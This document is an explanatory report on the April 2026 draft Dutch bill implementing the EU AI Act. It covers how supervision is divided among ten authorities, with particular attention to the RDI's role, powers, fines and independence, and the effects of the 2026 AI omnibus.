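# The Dutch AI Act implementation bill and the role of the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI)

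## What must Dutch law add to the AI Act, and which ministries decide it?

The *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2026), or implementation bill, is a draft Dutch statute on the supervision of artificial intelligence. It accompanies the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets common EU rules for developing, selling and using AI systems and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bill names the Dutch authorities that would check compliance and sets out their powers, including fines. The cabinet published the draft on 20 April 2026 for a six-week public consultation. It is not law, and Article 9.2, on entry into force, contains only a placeholder. After the consultation, the bill goes to the Council of State (the government's adviser on legislation) and both houses of parliament.

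The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. A Dutch company that sells an AI system must meet its requirements whether or not parliament passes the bill, and the bill adds very little to them. Conventus Law (2026), a legal news service, noted that the Netherlands did not use the limited room the AI Act leaves for extra national rules.

The AI Act cannot by itself give public authorities power over Dutch companies and public bodies. Beljaarts, then minister of Economic Affairs, explained in a written exchange with member of parliament Rajkowski that supervision and enforcement need a basis in a national act of parliament (Rajkowski and Beljaarts, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Rajkowski (VVD)*). Until there is one, a breach of the AI Act's prohibitions is still unlawful and a case can go to the civil courts. Beljaarts added that once a national act designates a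 supervisor, that supervisor could if necessary enforce retroactively.

Older laws fill part of the gap. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), can already act against algorithms that process personal data unlawfully. The digital infrastructure inspectorate, the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), can check algorithms that keep telecom networks stable and secure.

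### What the AI Act regulates and what it leaves to member states

The state secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate explained the proposed system to the House of Representatives in the cabinet letter, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). The AI Act's rules get stricter as the risk rises, and they fall into these groups:

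- Prohibited practices, such as manipulative AI and the untargeted scraping of facial images.
- High-risk systems under Annex I. These are products that EU law already regulates and that need an outside inspection, or safety parts of such products. Lifts, toys, medical devices and radio equipment are on the list.
- High-risk systems under Annex III, which lists eight areas of use with about thirty applications. Education, recruitment, policing, migration, credit scoring and critical infrastructure are among them.
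- Transparency duties. People must be able to know that they are talking to a chatbot, that a system is reading their emotions, or that an image is a deepfake.
- General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The European Commission supervises these models through its AI Office.

Member states must organise most of the supervision themselves, except for general-purpose models. Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to designate one or more market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems and can order measures against them. One of these authorities must serve as the single point of contact for the Commission and the public.

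Article 70 also requires notifying authorities. They assess and approve notified bodies, the outside organisations that must certify some high-risk systems before those systems go on sale. They also report these bodies to the Commission and monitor them afterwards. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can require certification by a notified body. For the other seven areas, the provider's own assessment is enough.

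Article 77 of the AI Act also requires each country to publish which existing bodies protect fundamental rights, because those bodies get access to information about AI systems. Finally, Article 99 requires member states to set the rules on penalties, within the Act's ceilings. Article 3.7 of the implementation bill lets the Dutch authorities fine up to the European maximum, and the bill sets no amounts of its own.

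The cabinet proposed ten market surveillance authorities, generally giving AI tasks to supervisors that already knew the field. The food and consumer product authority (NVWA), the labour inspectorate (NLA), the transport inspectorate (ILT), the health inspectorate (IGJ) and the RDI would each cover AI in products they already inspect. The RDI and the ILT would share critical infrastructure. The financial supervisors AFM and DNB would cover financial institutions, while the procurator general at the Supreme Court and the president of the Council of State's judicial division would supervise AI in the courts. The AP would cover nearly all the rest: most of Annex III, the transparency duties and the prohibited practices, with exceptions for finance. The cabinet took most of this design from the *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), the joint advice of the RDI and the AP.

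### An inspectorate and an independent authority

The RDI and the AP would also jointly coordinate the other supervisors, although their legal positions are quite different. The RDI is part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate (EZK). Its inspectors are civil servants who work under the minister, so the draft formally gives the RDI's powers to the minister.

The AP is a *zelfstandig bestuursorgaan*, an independent administrative body that exercises public authority under its own board, outside the ministerial hierarchy. Article 6.2 of the implementation bill would let the EZK minister give the AP policy rules on only two subjects: support for innovation, such as the test environment in which companies can get advice on the rules, and cooperation and data sharing between authorities. The minister would first have to consult the minister of Justice and Security. This power would not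 apply to the AP's work on high-risk systems in the most sensitive fields, such as policing and migration.

That exception follows from the AI Act, which sets special independence requirements for supervisors of AI in law enforcement, migration and border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes. An inspectorate inside a ministry would have trouble meeting them. No comparable requirement exists for radio equipment, and ministerial inspectorates have long done that kind of product control.

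Although the AP is independent, the bill would limit how it organises the new task. Article 6.1 would require it to put one board member other than the chair in charge of the AI Act, and decisions in that field would be valid only if that member voted for them. The AP would also have to separate its AI staff from its data protection staff, except in shared support services. The cabinet wants supervision of the AI Act and supervision of privacy law to have equal standing within the AP.

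### Who decides in The Hague

EZK leads the work on the bill, and its civil servants run the process. State secretary Aerdts signed the cabinet letter, also on behalf of colleagues at six other ministries: Interior and Kingdom Relations (BZK), Justice and Security, Finance, Social Affairs and Employment, Health, and Infrastructure and Water Management. In a note to the state secretary, EZK's digital economy department, the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, recommended a public consultation because of the public attention to AI, although one is not compulsory for a bill that implements EU law. The department planned to bring the bill back to the state secretary twice, once for the Council of Ministers and once before submission to the House.

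The draft has two signature lines, for the state secretary for Digital Economy and Sovereignty (EZK) and the state secretary of BZK, so BZK is a co-author of the bill. The other ministries are involved mainly because of the supervisors and product rules in their own fields.

| Ministry | Part in the system proposed in April 2026 | Notifying authority for |
|---|---|---|
| EZK | Leads and signs; the RDI belongs to it | Radio equipment, biometric systems |
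| BZK | Co-signs; would keep the list of fundamental rights authorities; helps public bodies comply | None |
| Justice and Security | Responsible for the AP | None |
| Finance | Responsible for policy on the AFM and DNB | None |
| Social Affairs | Labour inspectorate | Lifts, pressure equipment, explosion-proof equipment, professional machines and protective equipment |
| Health | Health inspectorate; consumer product rules that the NVWA enforces | Toys, gas appliances, medical devices, consumer machines and protective equipment |
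| Infrastructure | Transport inspectorate | Recreational craft, cableways |

The other ministries have a substantive role. For critical infrastructure, Article 2.2 of the implementation bill names both the EZK minister, who is responsible for the RDI, and the minister of Infrastructure, but doesn't specify which of them gets which sector. The EZK minister would decide that later by ministerial regulation, in agreement with the other minister concerned, and would divide companies between the AP and the financial supervisors in the same way. Article 6.3 would let the Finance minister give the AFM and DNB policy rules on innovation and cooperation, but only in agreement with the EZK minister. The Finance ministry also handled the consultation of the AFM. The AFM's *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026) records that Finance minister Heinen requested the assessment on 28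 April and received the answer on 11 June.

BZK's third task, helping public bodies comply, needs no new statute. Ministries, municipalities and agencies have duties under the AI Act because they use AI systems. BZK issued a factsheet for their senior managers, the *AI Verordening Factsheet Bestuurders* (2025), which an interdepartmental working group helped draw up. BZK also runs a mailbox for questions.

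It is less clear whether BZK also pays for the AP's work on algorithms. The AP has a separate department for this, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes, which identifies risks and promotes cooperation between supervisors. In his exchange with Rajkowski, Minister Beljaarts said that this department and the RDI had together received 3.1 million euros in 2024 to prepare for supervision of the AI Act. That money came from Economic Affairs. He mentioned no contribution from BZK, but the sum did not necessarily cover the department's regular budget.

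### The list of fundamental rights authorities

Article 77 is the only part of the Dutch preparations that the government completed before it had a bill. According to the letter to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the House of Representatives, the article is meant to support existing authorities when they encounter AI in their field and to give them suitable powers. The Netherlands missed the deadline of 2 November 2024. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Akkoord gevraagd op Kamerbrief inzake vaststelling van autoriteiten* (2024), a note asking the minister to sign the letter, explains that the AI Act does not specify which EU laws count as protecting fundamental rights, and that identifying the Dutch bodies that enforce such laws took longer than expected. The Commission allowed a few more weeks.

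The list the government published that autumn contains the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the AP in its data protection role, and four judicial bodies or officials that oversee data protection in the courts: the procurator general at the Supreme Court, the president of the Council of State's judicial division, and the boards of two appeal tribunals, one for social security and civil service cases and one for trade and industry. The AP, the procurator general and the president of the judicial division are also proposed market surveillance authorities.

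The minister of Economic Affairs signed first, as coordinating minister for the AI Act, but BZK and Justice had drawn up the list because they are responsible for the underlying law. Civil servants advised referring questions about it to those two ministries. Article 2.4 of the implementation bill would bring the formal duty closer to that practice by making the BZK minister responsible for the list, but it gives Justice no role.

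### When the rules apply, and what the AI omnibus changed

The April draft predates an important change to the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the AI omnibus, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Its main change delays the rules for high-risk systems. One reason given in the preamble is that member states were late in setting up their authorities, as the Netherlands was.

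The calendar below includes the omnibus changes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording side by side.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; member states' duty to designate authorities and set penalties |
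| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

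The law firm COBALT (2026) warned companies not to overlook the transparency duties, which the omnibus did not postpone in general. The AI systems that the RDI would supervise, in critical infrastructure and radio equipment, are all in the delayed categories. The prohibitions and transparency duties, most of which the AP would supervise, already apply. A late Dutch statute therefore leaves a larger immediate gap in the AP's supervision than in the RDI's.

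The omnibus also narrowed the powers of national supervisors. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises the provider of an AI system built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. It also supervises providers of AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises OpenAI as the provider of ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, but a Dutch firm that uses the chatbot remains under national supervision. The rule about a company's own models exempts critical infrastructure and Annex I products, so the RDI keeps its main fields and loses less authority than the AP.

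A Dutch authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the AI Office to look into it. The request must go through the single point of contact, which in the Dutch plan is the RDI, and the AI Office must respond within four months. National authorities must assist the AI Office with inspections on their territory.

Fundamental rights authorities, such as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, now have to request AI Act documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company where necessary. The fundamental rights authorities can still approach companies directly where other laws allow it. Handling these requests is extra work for the RDI and its fellow supervisors.

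Two changes to Annex I products affect the Dutch division of tasks. Radio equipment no longer counts as high-risk if it needs an outside inspection only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with other signals. This leaves the RDI with fewer high-risk products to supervise, though how many fewer depends on how many AI-equipped devices need inspection for other reasons. Machinery has moved to the part of Annex I where the AI Act hardly applies directly, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The April draft still treats machines as directly covered by the AI Act, and the cabinet letter assigns them to the NVWA and the labour inspectorate on that basis. The cabinet had announced that it would work the omnibus into the bill where necessary and possible, and the text on machinery will have to change.

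## What did the RDI and the AP advise, and how much did the cabinet adopt?

The ministers responsible for economic affairs, digitalisation and legal protection asked the RDI and the AP for joint advice, and the two began working on the supervision plan while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Both already brought other supervisors together, the RDI as chair of the working group on AI supervision and the AP as coordinating supervisor for algorithms. The RDI says the working group had more than 20 members.

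The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the RDI sent interim advice on 7 November 2023 and 16 May 2024. Their final advice, the *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), followed on 7 November 2024 with both earlier letters as annexes. The supervisors worked out the content in workshops, and the council of inspectorates and the AI chamber of the cooperation platform for digital supervisors then approved each letter. The advice is therefore an agreement among the bodies that would carry out the supervision, rather than an outside assessment. The supervisors said they aimed to resolve the AI Act's complexity among themselves instead of passing it on to the organisations they supervise.

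### One broad supervisor or many specialists

In November 2023 the RDI and the AP considered AI in regulated products easy to assign, because the five authorities that already checked those products could check the AI in them too. The Annex III areas were harder, because most fell outside the remit of these five. They wrote that the government could either appoint the closest existing supervisor for each area, such as the education inspectorate for schools, or appoint one authority for many areas and have it draw on specialists' knowledge. Some areas, such as access to public services, had no obvious specialist, so a broad authority would be necessary in any case.

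By May 2024 the supervisors had compared the options area by area and rejected the specialist option for most of Annex III. An education inspector sees how a school uses a system, but the company that built it may have nothing else to do with education. A market surveillance authority must be able to act against that company, its importers and its distributors, and have the system taken off the market. It also needs to understand risks to all fundamental rights, but most inspectorates protect only some of them. Each inspectorate would have needed a much wider remit and its own AI specialists, at considerable cost.

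The AP and the RDI therefore proposed the AP as supervisor for most of Annex III. The AP had an algorithm department, and its data protection work had given it experience with IT suppliers. For policing, migration and the courts, the AI Act left little choice, since it requires the supervisor to be the data protection authority or a body that meets comparable conditions.

The RDI and the AP made exceptions where a supervisor already knew the whole field. The AFM and DNB would supervise credit scoring and insurance pricing, because the AI Act builds on existing financial law in financial services. In critical infrastructure, the RDI would in most cases supervise digital infrastructure, gas, heating and electricity, and the ILT would supervise road traffic and water. A company's usual supervisor would keep the case even if the system strictly belonged in another category.

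The AP would also enforce the prohibitions, most of which relate closely to Annex III uses such as biometrics and policing. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people overlap with consumer law, so the AP would have to work closely with the consumer and market authority, the ACM. In their final advice, the supervisors recommended that the AFM enforce these two bans where financial institutions are involved.

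### The RDI as support and safety net

The final advice gave more detail on product supervision. Each of the five product supervisors would learn enough about AI to judge its effects in its own field. The RDI would help any supervisor that lacked deeper technical knowledge or could not build it up efficiently.

The RDI would also coordinate the product supervisors, collect information for reports to the European Commission and raise problems that nobody else had taken up. If an AI system did not fit within one product supervisor's field, the RDI would be responsible for it and would need the legal power to act. The supervisors had not yet decided whether the RDI would then enforce the rules itself or partly through other supervisors.

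The RDI and the AP give the example of a machine for professional use whose AI fails and makes food unsafe. The labour inspectorate supervises such machines and the NVWA supervises food safety, so it is unclear which of them should act.

They proposed a similar arrangement for certification. The existing notifying authorities would continue to assess the organisations that certify products. The RDI would advise most of these authorities and have a *bezemfunctie* (catch-all role), handling applications that covered several product fields, fell outside Annex I or concerned only the AI Act.

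The supervisors recommended that the AP oversee the transparency duties, except in finance, where the AFM and DNB would do so. Dividing the work among several authorities along the lines of Annexes I and III would have fragmented it, because some chatbots and image generators serve several fields at once. It would also have required another supervisor for the many systems that are not high-risk.

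They also wanted the RDI and the AP to coordinate expertise on general-purpose models. There are too many of them for the AI Office to check each one, and its authority over some open-source models is limited. National supervisors would often be the first to notice the models' effects in practice.

### The ten authorities and the reasons for spreading supervision

The advice involved eight market surveillance authorities. The cabinet kept all eight and added two for the courts. In the cabinet letter of April 2026, it divided the work as follows:

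- AP: biometrics, education, employment, public services and benefits, emergency services, law enforcement, migration and democratic processes; credit scoring and insurance pricing outside financial services; prohibitions and transparency duties outside the financial exceptions.
- RDI: radio equipment and part of critical infrastructure.
- ILT: recreational craft, cableways and the other part of critical infrastructure.
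- NVWA: toys, gas appliances, and machines and protective equipment for consumers.
- Labour inspectorate (NLA): lifts, pressure equipment, explosion-proof equipment, and machines and protective equipment for professional use.
- Health inspectorate (IGJ): medical devices, including those for laboratory diagnosis.
- AFM: credit scoring and insurance pricing in financial services, together with DNB; transparency duties of financial institutions, also with DNB; the bans on manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions.
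- DNB: the financial tasks that it shares with the AFM.
- Procurator general at the Supreme Court: AI that the courts and the procurator general's own office develop and use, except at the Council of State.
- President of the Council of State's judicial division: AI that this division develops and uses.

A diagram with the letter, *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur*, groups these tasks under two headings: wider tasks for familiar supervisors, and new areas brought together under one supervisor. The headings match the cabinet's main reasons. It wanted organisations to deal with a supervisor they already knew, and to avoid several supervisors checking the same product. Where no familiar supervisor existed, it preferred one authority, so that several inspectorates would not each have to build new expertise. Coordination by the RDI and the AP would keep the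 interpretation of the rules consistent.

In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a set of written questions about the letter, members of the liberal VVD objected that the cabinet had explained its choice without justifying it. Their objection has merit, because the cabinet did not compare its plan with a single central supervisor. But the cabinet did point out that the AI Act by default assigns regulated products and financial institutions to their existing supervisors. A country may deviate from this default if it gives reasons, but the cabinet saw no reason to. Seven of the ten authorities follow from the default.

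### How much is "largely"?

In the letter, the cabinet said it had largely adopted the advice. Members of the PRO group in the Tweede Kamer asked where it had deviated and why. The table compares the advice with the letter and the April 2026 draft of the implementation bill. Where the draft names the EZK minister, the RDI would generally do the work.

| Subject | Advice | Cabinet letter | Bill, April 2026 draft |
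|---|---|---|---|
| Annex I | Five product supervisors; RDI coordinates and handles systems that cross product fields | Same five supervisors; no special RDI role for such systems | Changes to existing product laws; EZK minister for radio equipment only |
| Annex III, except courts | AP for most; RDI and ILT for critical infrastructure; AFM and DNB for financial services | Same | Same, with ministers in place of the RDI and ILT |
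| Prohibitions | AP; AFM for manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions | Same | AP, AFM and DNB |
| Transparency | AP; AFM and DNB for financial institutions | Same | AP and AFM |
| Courts | AP, with a warning about judicial independence | Procurator general and president of the judicial division | Same as letter, with limited powers |
| Single point of contact | No body proposed | RDI | EZK minister |
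| Coordination | RDI and AP together; RDI in particular for Annex I | RDI and AP together | EZK minister and AP together |
| Certification bodies | Existing notifying authorities; RDI for the remainder | Existing notifying authorities; EZK minister, with RDI staff, for biometrics | Same as letter |
| Cooperation agreements | Legal basis for agreements among all supervisors involved with AI | Agreements with sectoral supervisors expected | Compulsory protocol for AI Act authorities; narrower rules for others |
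| Resources | Sufficient money and staff as a condition for every task | Extra money or a shift within existing budgets, still under study | No budget; authorities may charge operators for costs |

The cabinet did largely adopt the advice on who supervises what. It chose a different supervisor only for the courts, a subject the advice had left partly open. The supervisors had proposed the AP, but warned that the AI Act forbids supervision that harms judicial independence and that the consequences needed more study. To address this, the cabinet chose two judicial officers who already oversee data protection in the courts.

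The choice of the RDI as single point of contact doesn't conflict with the advice either. In a related proposal, the supervisors asked for a legal basis for a national secretariat, run by the RDI and the AP, to prepare the Dutch contribution to the AI Board, in which the member states work together. The draft only gives the minister and the AP a general task of contributing to consistent application of the AI Act in the EU.

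### What happened to the RDI's safety-net role

The draft differs most from the advice in how it treats systems that cross product fields. Article 5.4 would give the EZK minister and the AP a joint task to coordinate supervision nationally and to help the other authorities with expertise and infrastructure. The supervisors had asked for a joint coordinating task, but the article doesn't include their separate proposal to make the RDI the coordinator for Annex I.

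That omission may have little practical effect. The minister and the AP would have to record their working arrangements in a protocol, and could agree in it that the RDI will take the lead on products. The first interim advice already recommended that the RDI coordinate product supervision and the AP coordinate supervision under Annex III.

The draft assigns supervision of Annex I systems through the existing product laws. Each authority receives powers only for the products under its own law, even when a system crosses product fields. For radio equipment, Article 8.2 would add the AI Act to the Telecommunications Act and make the EZK minister the authority. No article gives the minister powers over AI in other products when responsibility is unclear. A wireless talking toy, for example, can fall under both the toy rules and the radio equipment rules. The NVWA and the RDI would each have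 powers under their own law and would have to coordinate.

A protocol can settle which of two competent authorities acts first, but neither a protocol nor the bill's explanatory memorandum can give an authority a power that the law does not contain. The memorandum acknowledges that areas of application are not always clearly separated, as the NVB, the Dutch banking association, noted in its consultation response. The draft allows ministerial regulations to set the boundaries in critical infrastructure and finance, but not for Annex I products. The cabinet left out the RDI's proposed safety-net power and did not discuss it in its letter.

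The difference is smaller for certification. The supervisors wanted the RDI to handle applications outside Annex I. In practice, these concern only biometrics, and RDI staff would handle them for the EZK minister, so the cabinet adopted most of that proposal. It left out the proposed role for the RDI in applications that span several product fields. An organisation that wanted to certify AI in both toys and radio equipment would apparently have to deal separately with the Health minister and the EZK minister.

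### Finance and the organisation of the AP

The letter and the draft differ on DNB's role. According to the letter's text, only the AFM would join the AP in enforcing the prohibitions, while both the AFM and DNB would supervise transparency in finance. Article 2.2 of the draft lists DNB under the prohibitions but not under transparency. The diagram accompanying the letter matches neither, because a note in it mentions the AFM and DNB together for both subjects.

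This looks more like a drafting error than a change of policy. The minister could limit DNB's role in the prohibitions through the planned regulation that divides companies among the supervisors. But that regulation could not add DNB to the transparency article, so the cabinet would have to change the bill to follow its own letter.

The wish to keep AI supervision apart from data protection came partly from the AP itself. In May 2024 it wrote that it wanted the new task to be separately recognisable within the organisation, because product supervision works differently from data protection supervision. It planned to follow the example of its algorithm department. The cabinet went further in the same direction by making this separation a legal requirement and giving one board member the decisive vote, which the supervisors had not proposed.

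### Cooperation and money

The supervisors had considered cooperation essential to their design because a few broad authorities would depend on the knowledge of many specialists. They gave the example of a system for assessing pupils that nearly all Dutch secondary schools use. If the system turned out to discriminate, the market surveillance authority could order the producer to recall and repair it, and could restrict its use in the meantime, which would suddenly leave schools without it. The authority would need to consult the education inspectorate about how to stop the harm without disrupting education.

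The AP and the RDI asked for a legal basis for one general agreement among the supervisors, with additional agreements between pairs of them. The general agreement could cover incidents, current investigations, overlapping powers and disagreements about whether to intervene. They also wanted a broad right to share information with all supervisors involved.

The draft is stricter than that in some respects and narrower in others. Article 5.1 would require the AI Act authorities to conclude and publish a cooperation protocol that includes arrangements for interpreting terms consistently. The education inspectorate is not one of these authorities. Article 5.2 would allow a market surveillance authority and another supervisor to exchange information, but only if a ministerial regulation names both of them and the information is necessary for a legal task. The draft contains no general basis for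 agreements with sectoral supervisors, although the cabinet's letter called such agreements an obvious step.

The draft would remove one obstacle the supervisors had identified. Financial law restricts what the AFM and DNB may do with confidential information. Article 8.8 would allow them to use such information for their AI Act tasks and share it with the AP, but the article does not mention the RDI.

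The supervisors wrote in May 2024 that an agreement on their tasks would also require an agreement on resources, including resources for inspectorates that would not become market surveillance authorities. They repeated in the final advice that their plan would work only with sufficient staff and funding. The cabinet accepted that supervisors must be able to do the new work, but it left open whether they would receive extra money or have to shift priorities within their existing budgets. It would submit the bill to the House only once it had found full funding.

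Article 3.9 of the draft would let authorities recover costs from the operators they supervise, at rates set by ministerial regulation. These fees could cover part of the cost of individual cases, but they would not pay for the expertise that supervisors need before they can start. On 17 November 2026, members of parliament El Boujdaini and Kathmann submitted an amended motion on the 2027 EZK budget, the *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig* (2026), about taking stock of what supervision of the AI Act requires.

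## What would the bill let the RDI do, and what would the minister control?

The April 2026 draft of the implementation bill (*Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*) gives the RDI's tasks to "Onze Minister" (Our Minister), whom Article 1.1 defines as the minister of Economic Affairs and Climate. The draft does not mention the RDI, but RDI officials would do the work on the minister's behalf.

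Under Article 3.1, the minister would appoint individual inspectors and publish the appointments in the Staatscourant, the government gazette. Dutch administrative law then gives those inspectors their own powers to demand information, examine records and enter business premises, and companies must cooperate.

The power to impose orders and fines, by contrast, would belong to the minister. The minister can authorise the RDI's inspector general and other officials to use it in the minister's name, an arrangement known as a mandate. A decision made under a mandate is legally the minister's own. The minister can also take the decision personally, instruct the official on a single case, or withdraw the mandate. An inspector who reported a breach cannot hold the mandate to impose the fine for it.

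The Dutch bill implementing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, also makes the minister the market surveillance authority (Staatscourant, 2025). Yet in *Resultaat UHT Uitvoeringswet verordening cyberweerbaarheid*, a review of whether that bill was workable, the RDI described the powers as divided between itself and the Dutch accreditation council. The law firm De Clercq likewise writes that Article 2.3 of the AI bill makes the RDI the central contact point, although the article names the minister. These readings are probably right in practice, but the draft AI bill would not stop a later minister from moving the work to another part of the ministry.

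### Critical infrastructure and certification bodies

Article 2.2 would make the EZK minister and the minister of Infrastructure the authorities for AI in critical infrastructure. In Annex III of the AI Act, this category covers AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble mentions systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity, a field in which the RDI has other tasks.

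Both ministers would have authority over all of these sectors until a ministerial regulation divides the sectors between them, so the two inspectorates need the regulation before they start.

The draft also does not settle whether the RDI would keep the Dutch register of critical infrastructure systems. Providers must enter most Annex III systems in an EU database, but the AI Act requires those for critical infrastructure to be registered at national level. Article 7.2 of the draft has a heading on this subject, but only a placeholder beneath it.

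Article 2.1 would let the minister approve notified bodies for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, except for systems intended for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities. For those systems, the AI Act makes the market surveillance authority, which is the AP in the Dutch plan, act as the notified body.

Article 2.2 would also make the minister responsible for enforcing the rules on notified bodies, and Article 3.7 would allow the minister to fine a body that breaks them. The same minister would therefore approve, monitor and penalise these bodies. One safeguard in the AI Act against careless approvals is that the people who assess an applicant may not decide whether to approve it, so the RDI would have to give those jobs to different people.

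### Contact point, coordination and the regulatory sandbox

Article 2.3 would make the EZK minister the single point of contact. The minister would qualify for this role by supervising critical infrastructure.

Under their joint coordinating task in Article 5.4, the minister and the AP could, for example, run a shared facility for testing AI systems. Only the minister could set further rules on such support, by ministerial regulation. Neither the minister nor the AP would gain the power to overrule the other eight authorities or settle disputes between them, so coordination would depend on agreement.

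The regulatory sandbox is a supervised environment in which companies can develop and test an AI system before they sell it. They agree on a plan with the authority and receive guidance on the rules. Participants remain liable for any damage they cause, but the authority cannot fine them under the AI Act if they follow the plan and the guidance in good faith.

De Clercq described the sandbox as a joint project that the AP and the RDI would launch later in 2026. Article 4.1 of the draft would make all market surveillance authorities jointly responsible for setting it up. Each authority would handle the systems it would supervise on the market. If a system falls under several authorities, any of them could admit the applicant after informing the others. An authority could also cap its capacity for a given period and refuse applications above the cap.

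Suppose a company wants to train an AI system to predict faults in the electricity grid, using household consumption data that it collected for another purpose. The RDI would decide whether to admit the company to the sandbox, and the AP would advise the RDI on whether the company meets the AI Act's conditions for reusing personal data there.

The EZK minister could set rules for much of the sandbox, including admission criteria, fees and the distribution of places. The minister could also designate one authority to receive all applications. These rules would apply to the AP and the financial supervisors as well as to the RDI.

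Companies may also test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside the sandbox, with approval from the market surveillance authority. Article 4.2 of the bill would let the authority attach conditions, and breaching them could lead to a fine. Under the AI Act, an application counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. The RDI would therefore need enough technical staff to assess applications within that time.

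### AI in radio equipment

AI in radio equipment follows a separate legal route. Article 1.2 excludes high-risk AI in Annex I products, which include radio equipment, from chapters 2 and 3 of the bill. Those chapters designate the authorities and set out their powers.

The bill would put the equivalent provisions for radio equipment in the Telecommunications Act. A new Article 15.7d would extend the act's existing surveillance powers to high-risk AI. The maximum fines would be the same as for critical infrastructure. RDI inspectors could then check a device's AI and its radio functions under a single Dutch act.

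The exclusion covers only the rules for high-risk systems. The draft's chapters on the sandbox and on cooperation would still apply to radio equipment, and so would the AP's powers over prohibited practices and transparency. For example, if a wireless home assistant contained a high-risk safety component, the RDI would check that component, while the AP would check whether users can tell they are talking to a machine.

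### From investigation to order

Chapter 3 contains the powers for critical infrastructure and the other fields outside Annex I. Many of these powers implement the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation, which sets out what national authorities must be able to do when they check products. The AP and the financial supervisors would have the same powers in their own fields.

Article 3.2 would allow inspectors to enter a home without the occupant's consent, which ordinary Dutch inspection powers do not allow. They could bring equipment, demand documents and carry out checks. An examining magistrate would have to authorise entry in advance. The request would have to explain why entry is proportionate and why a less intrusive method would not be enough. This power could matter when a small developer runs a business from home.

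Under Article 3.3, inspectors could use a false identity to obtain or access an AI system. They could then see what an ordinary customer sees, without alerting the supplier. The draft requires the method to be necessary for the task, but it does not require a magistrate's authorisation. Afterwards, the inspector would have to write a report giving the reasons, the false details used, the period and the findings.

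The draft sets stricter conditions for orders about websites and apps, which Article 3.4 would allow only if an AI system poses a serious risk and no other effective remedy exists. The authority could first order whoever controls the content to remove it, restrict access or show users a warning. If that party does not comply in time, the authority could order an online service provider to take reasonable steps to restrict access. A magistrate would have to authorise each order, and no order could lead to internet traffic being blocked or filtered. The RDI could therefore have an unsafe app removed from an online store but could not make internet providers block a website.

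Most cases would probably involve the ordinary corrective measures in Article 3.5. If an AI system poses a risk and breaks the rules, the authority can require the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Under the AI Act, the company gets at most 15 working days for this. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system. The authority can also intervene when a provider has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk, or when a system meets all the requirements but still poses a risk.

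Article 3.6 would let the authority enforce compliance through an administrative order, under which it can correct the violation itself at the offender's expense. The power to recover costs in Article 3.9 is broader, because it would cover costs connected with the use of any supervisory power and the article does not limit charges to companies that broke the rules.

### How high a fine could be

Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for breaching the duties on high-risk systems at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies.

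A company with a turnover of 2 billion euros might sell an AI system for controlling an electricity grid. If RDI inspectors found that it had no proper risk management, the maximum fine would be 3 percent of the company's turnover, or 60 million euros, because that is more than 15 million. The table compares this company with a small firm that sells the same kind of system.

| Breach | Turnover of €2 billion | Small firm, turnover of €20 million |
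|---|---|---|
| Duties on high-risk systems | €60 million | €600,000 |
| Misleading information to the authority | €20 million | €200,000 |

For large companies, the percentage determines the first ceiling once turnover exceeds 500 million euros. A large company with a turnover of 100 million euros would still face a ceiling of 15 million euros, which is 15% of its turnover.

These are maximums, and the actual fine could be far lower. The authority must consider the seriousness and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, whether the company acted intentionally and how well it cooperated. Under Article 3.7 of the draft, ignoring a corrective measure would carry the same maximum fine as breaching the duties on high-risk systems. The draft makes no exception for public bodies, although the AI Act lets member states decide how far fines apply to them.

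### Would the RDI be independent enough?

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It does not require them to be separate from a ministry or expressly forbid a minister from instructing them. EU data protection law requires complete independence and forbids supervisors to take instructions from anyone. The AI Act applies that stricter standard only to the sensitive fields described earlier, such as policing and migration, and the RDI would supervise none of them.

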